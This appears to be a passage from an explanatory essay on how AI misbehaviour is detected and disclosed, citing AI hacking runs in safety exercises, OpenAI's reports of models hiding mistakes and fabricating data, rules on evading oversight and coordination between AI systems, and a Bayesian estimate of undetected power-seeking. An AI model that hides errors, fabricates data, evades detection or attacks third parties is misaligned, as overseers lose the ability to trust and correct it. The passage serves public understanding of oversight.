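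The records can also make AI systems look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use, because many of the known intrusions come from exercises in which developers had switched off safeguards and told the model to hack something. The figure of nine out of 43 runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often Claude attacks third parties during everyday tasks. But tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures that earlier evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

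Disclosure has improved somewhat since the summer. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training or evaluation, including attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data. OpenAI's new reporting rules also cover attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate its four intrusions. But outside investigators usually arrive after a company has noticed a problem, and a careful AI would try to avoid detection.

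The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence that none has occurred if a real case would probably have been detected and reported. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that an AI system has already taken a step towards power for its own ends. If such a step had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of any report should lower the estimate to about 0.2 percent. If that chance were only 30 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 1.4 percent. The Philadelphia tip suggests that the lower detection rate is not absurd, since Anthropic took 72 days to find what Haiku 4.5 had done even though the model made no known attempt to hide it.
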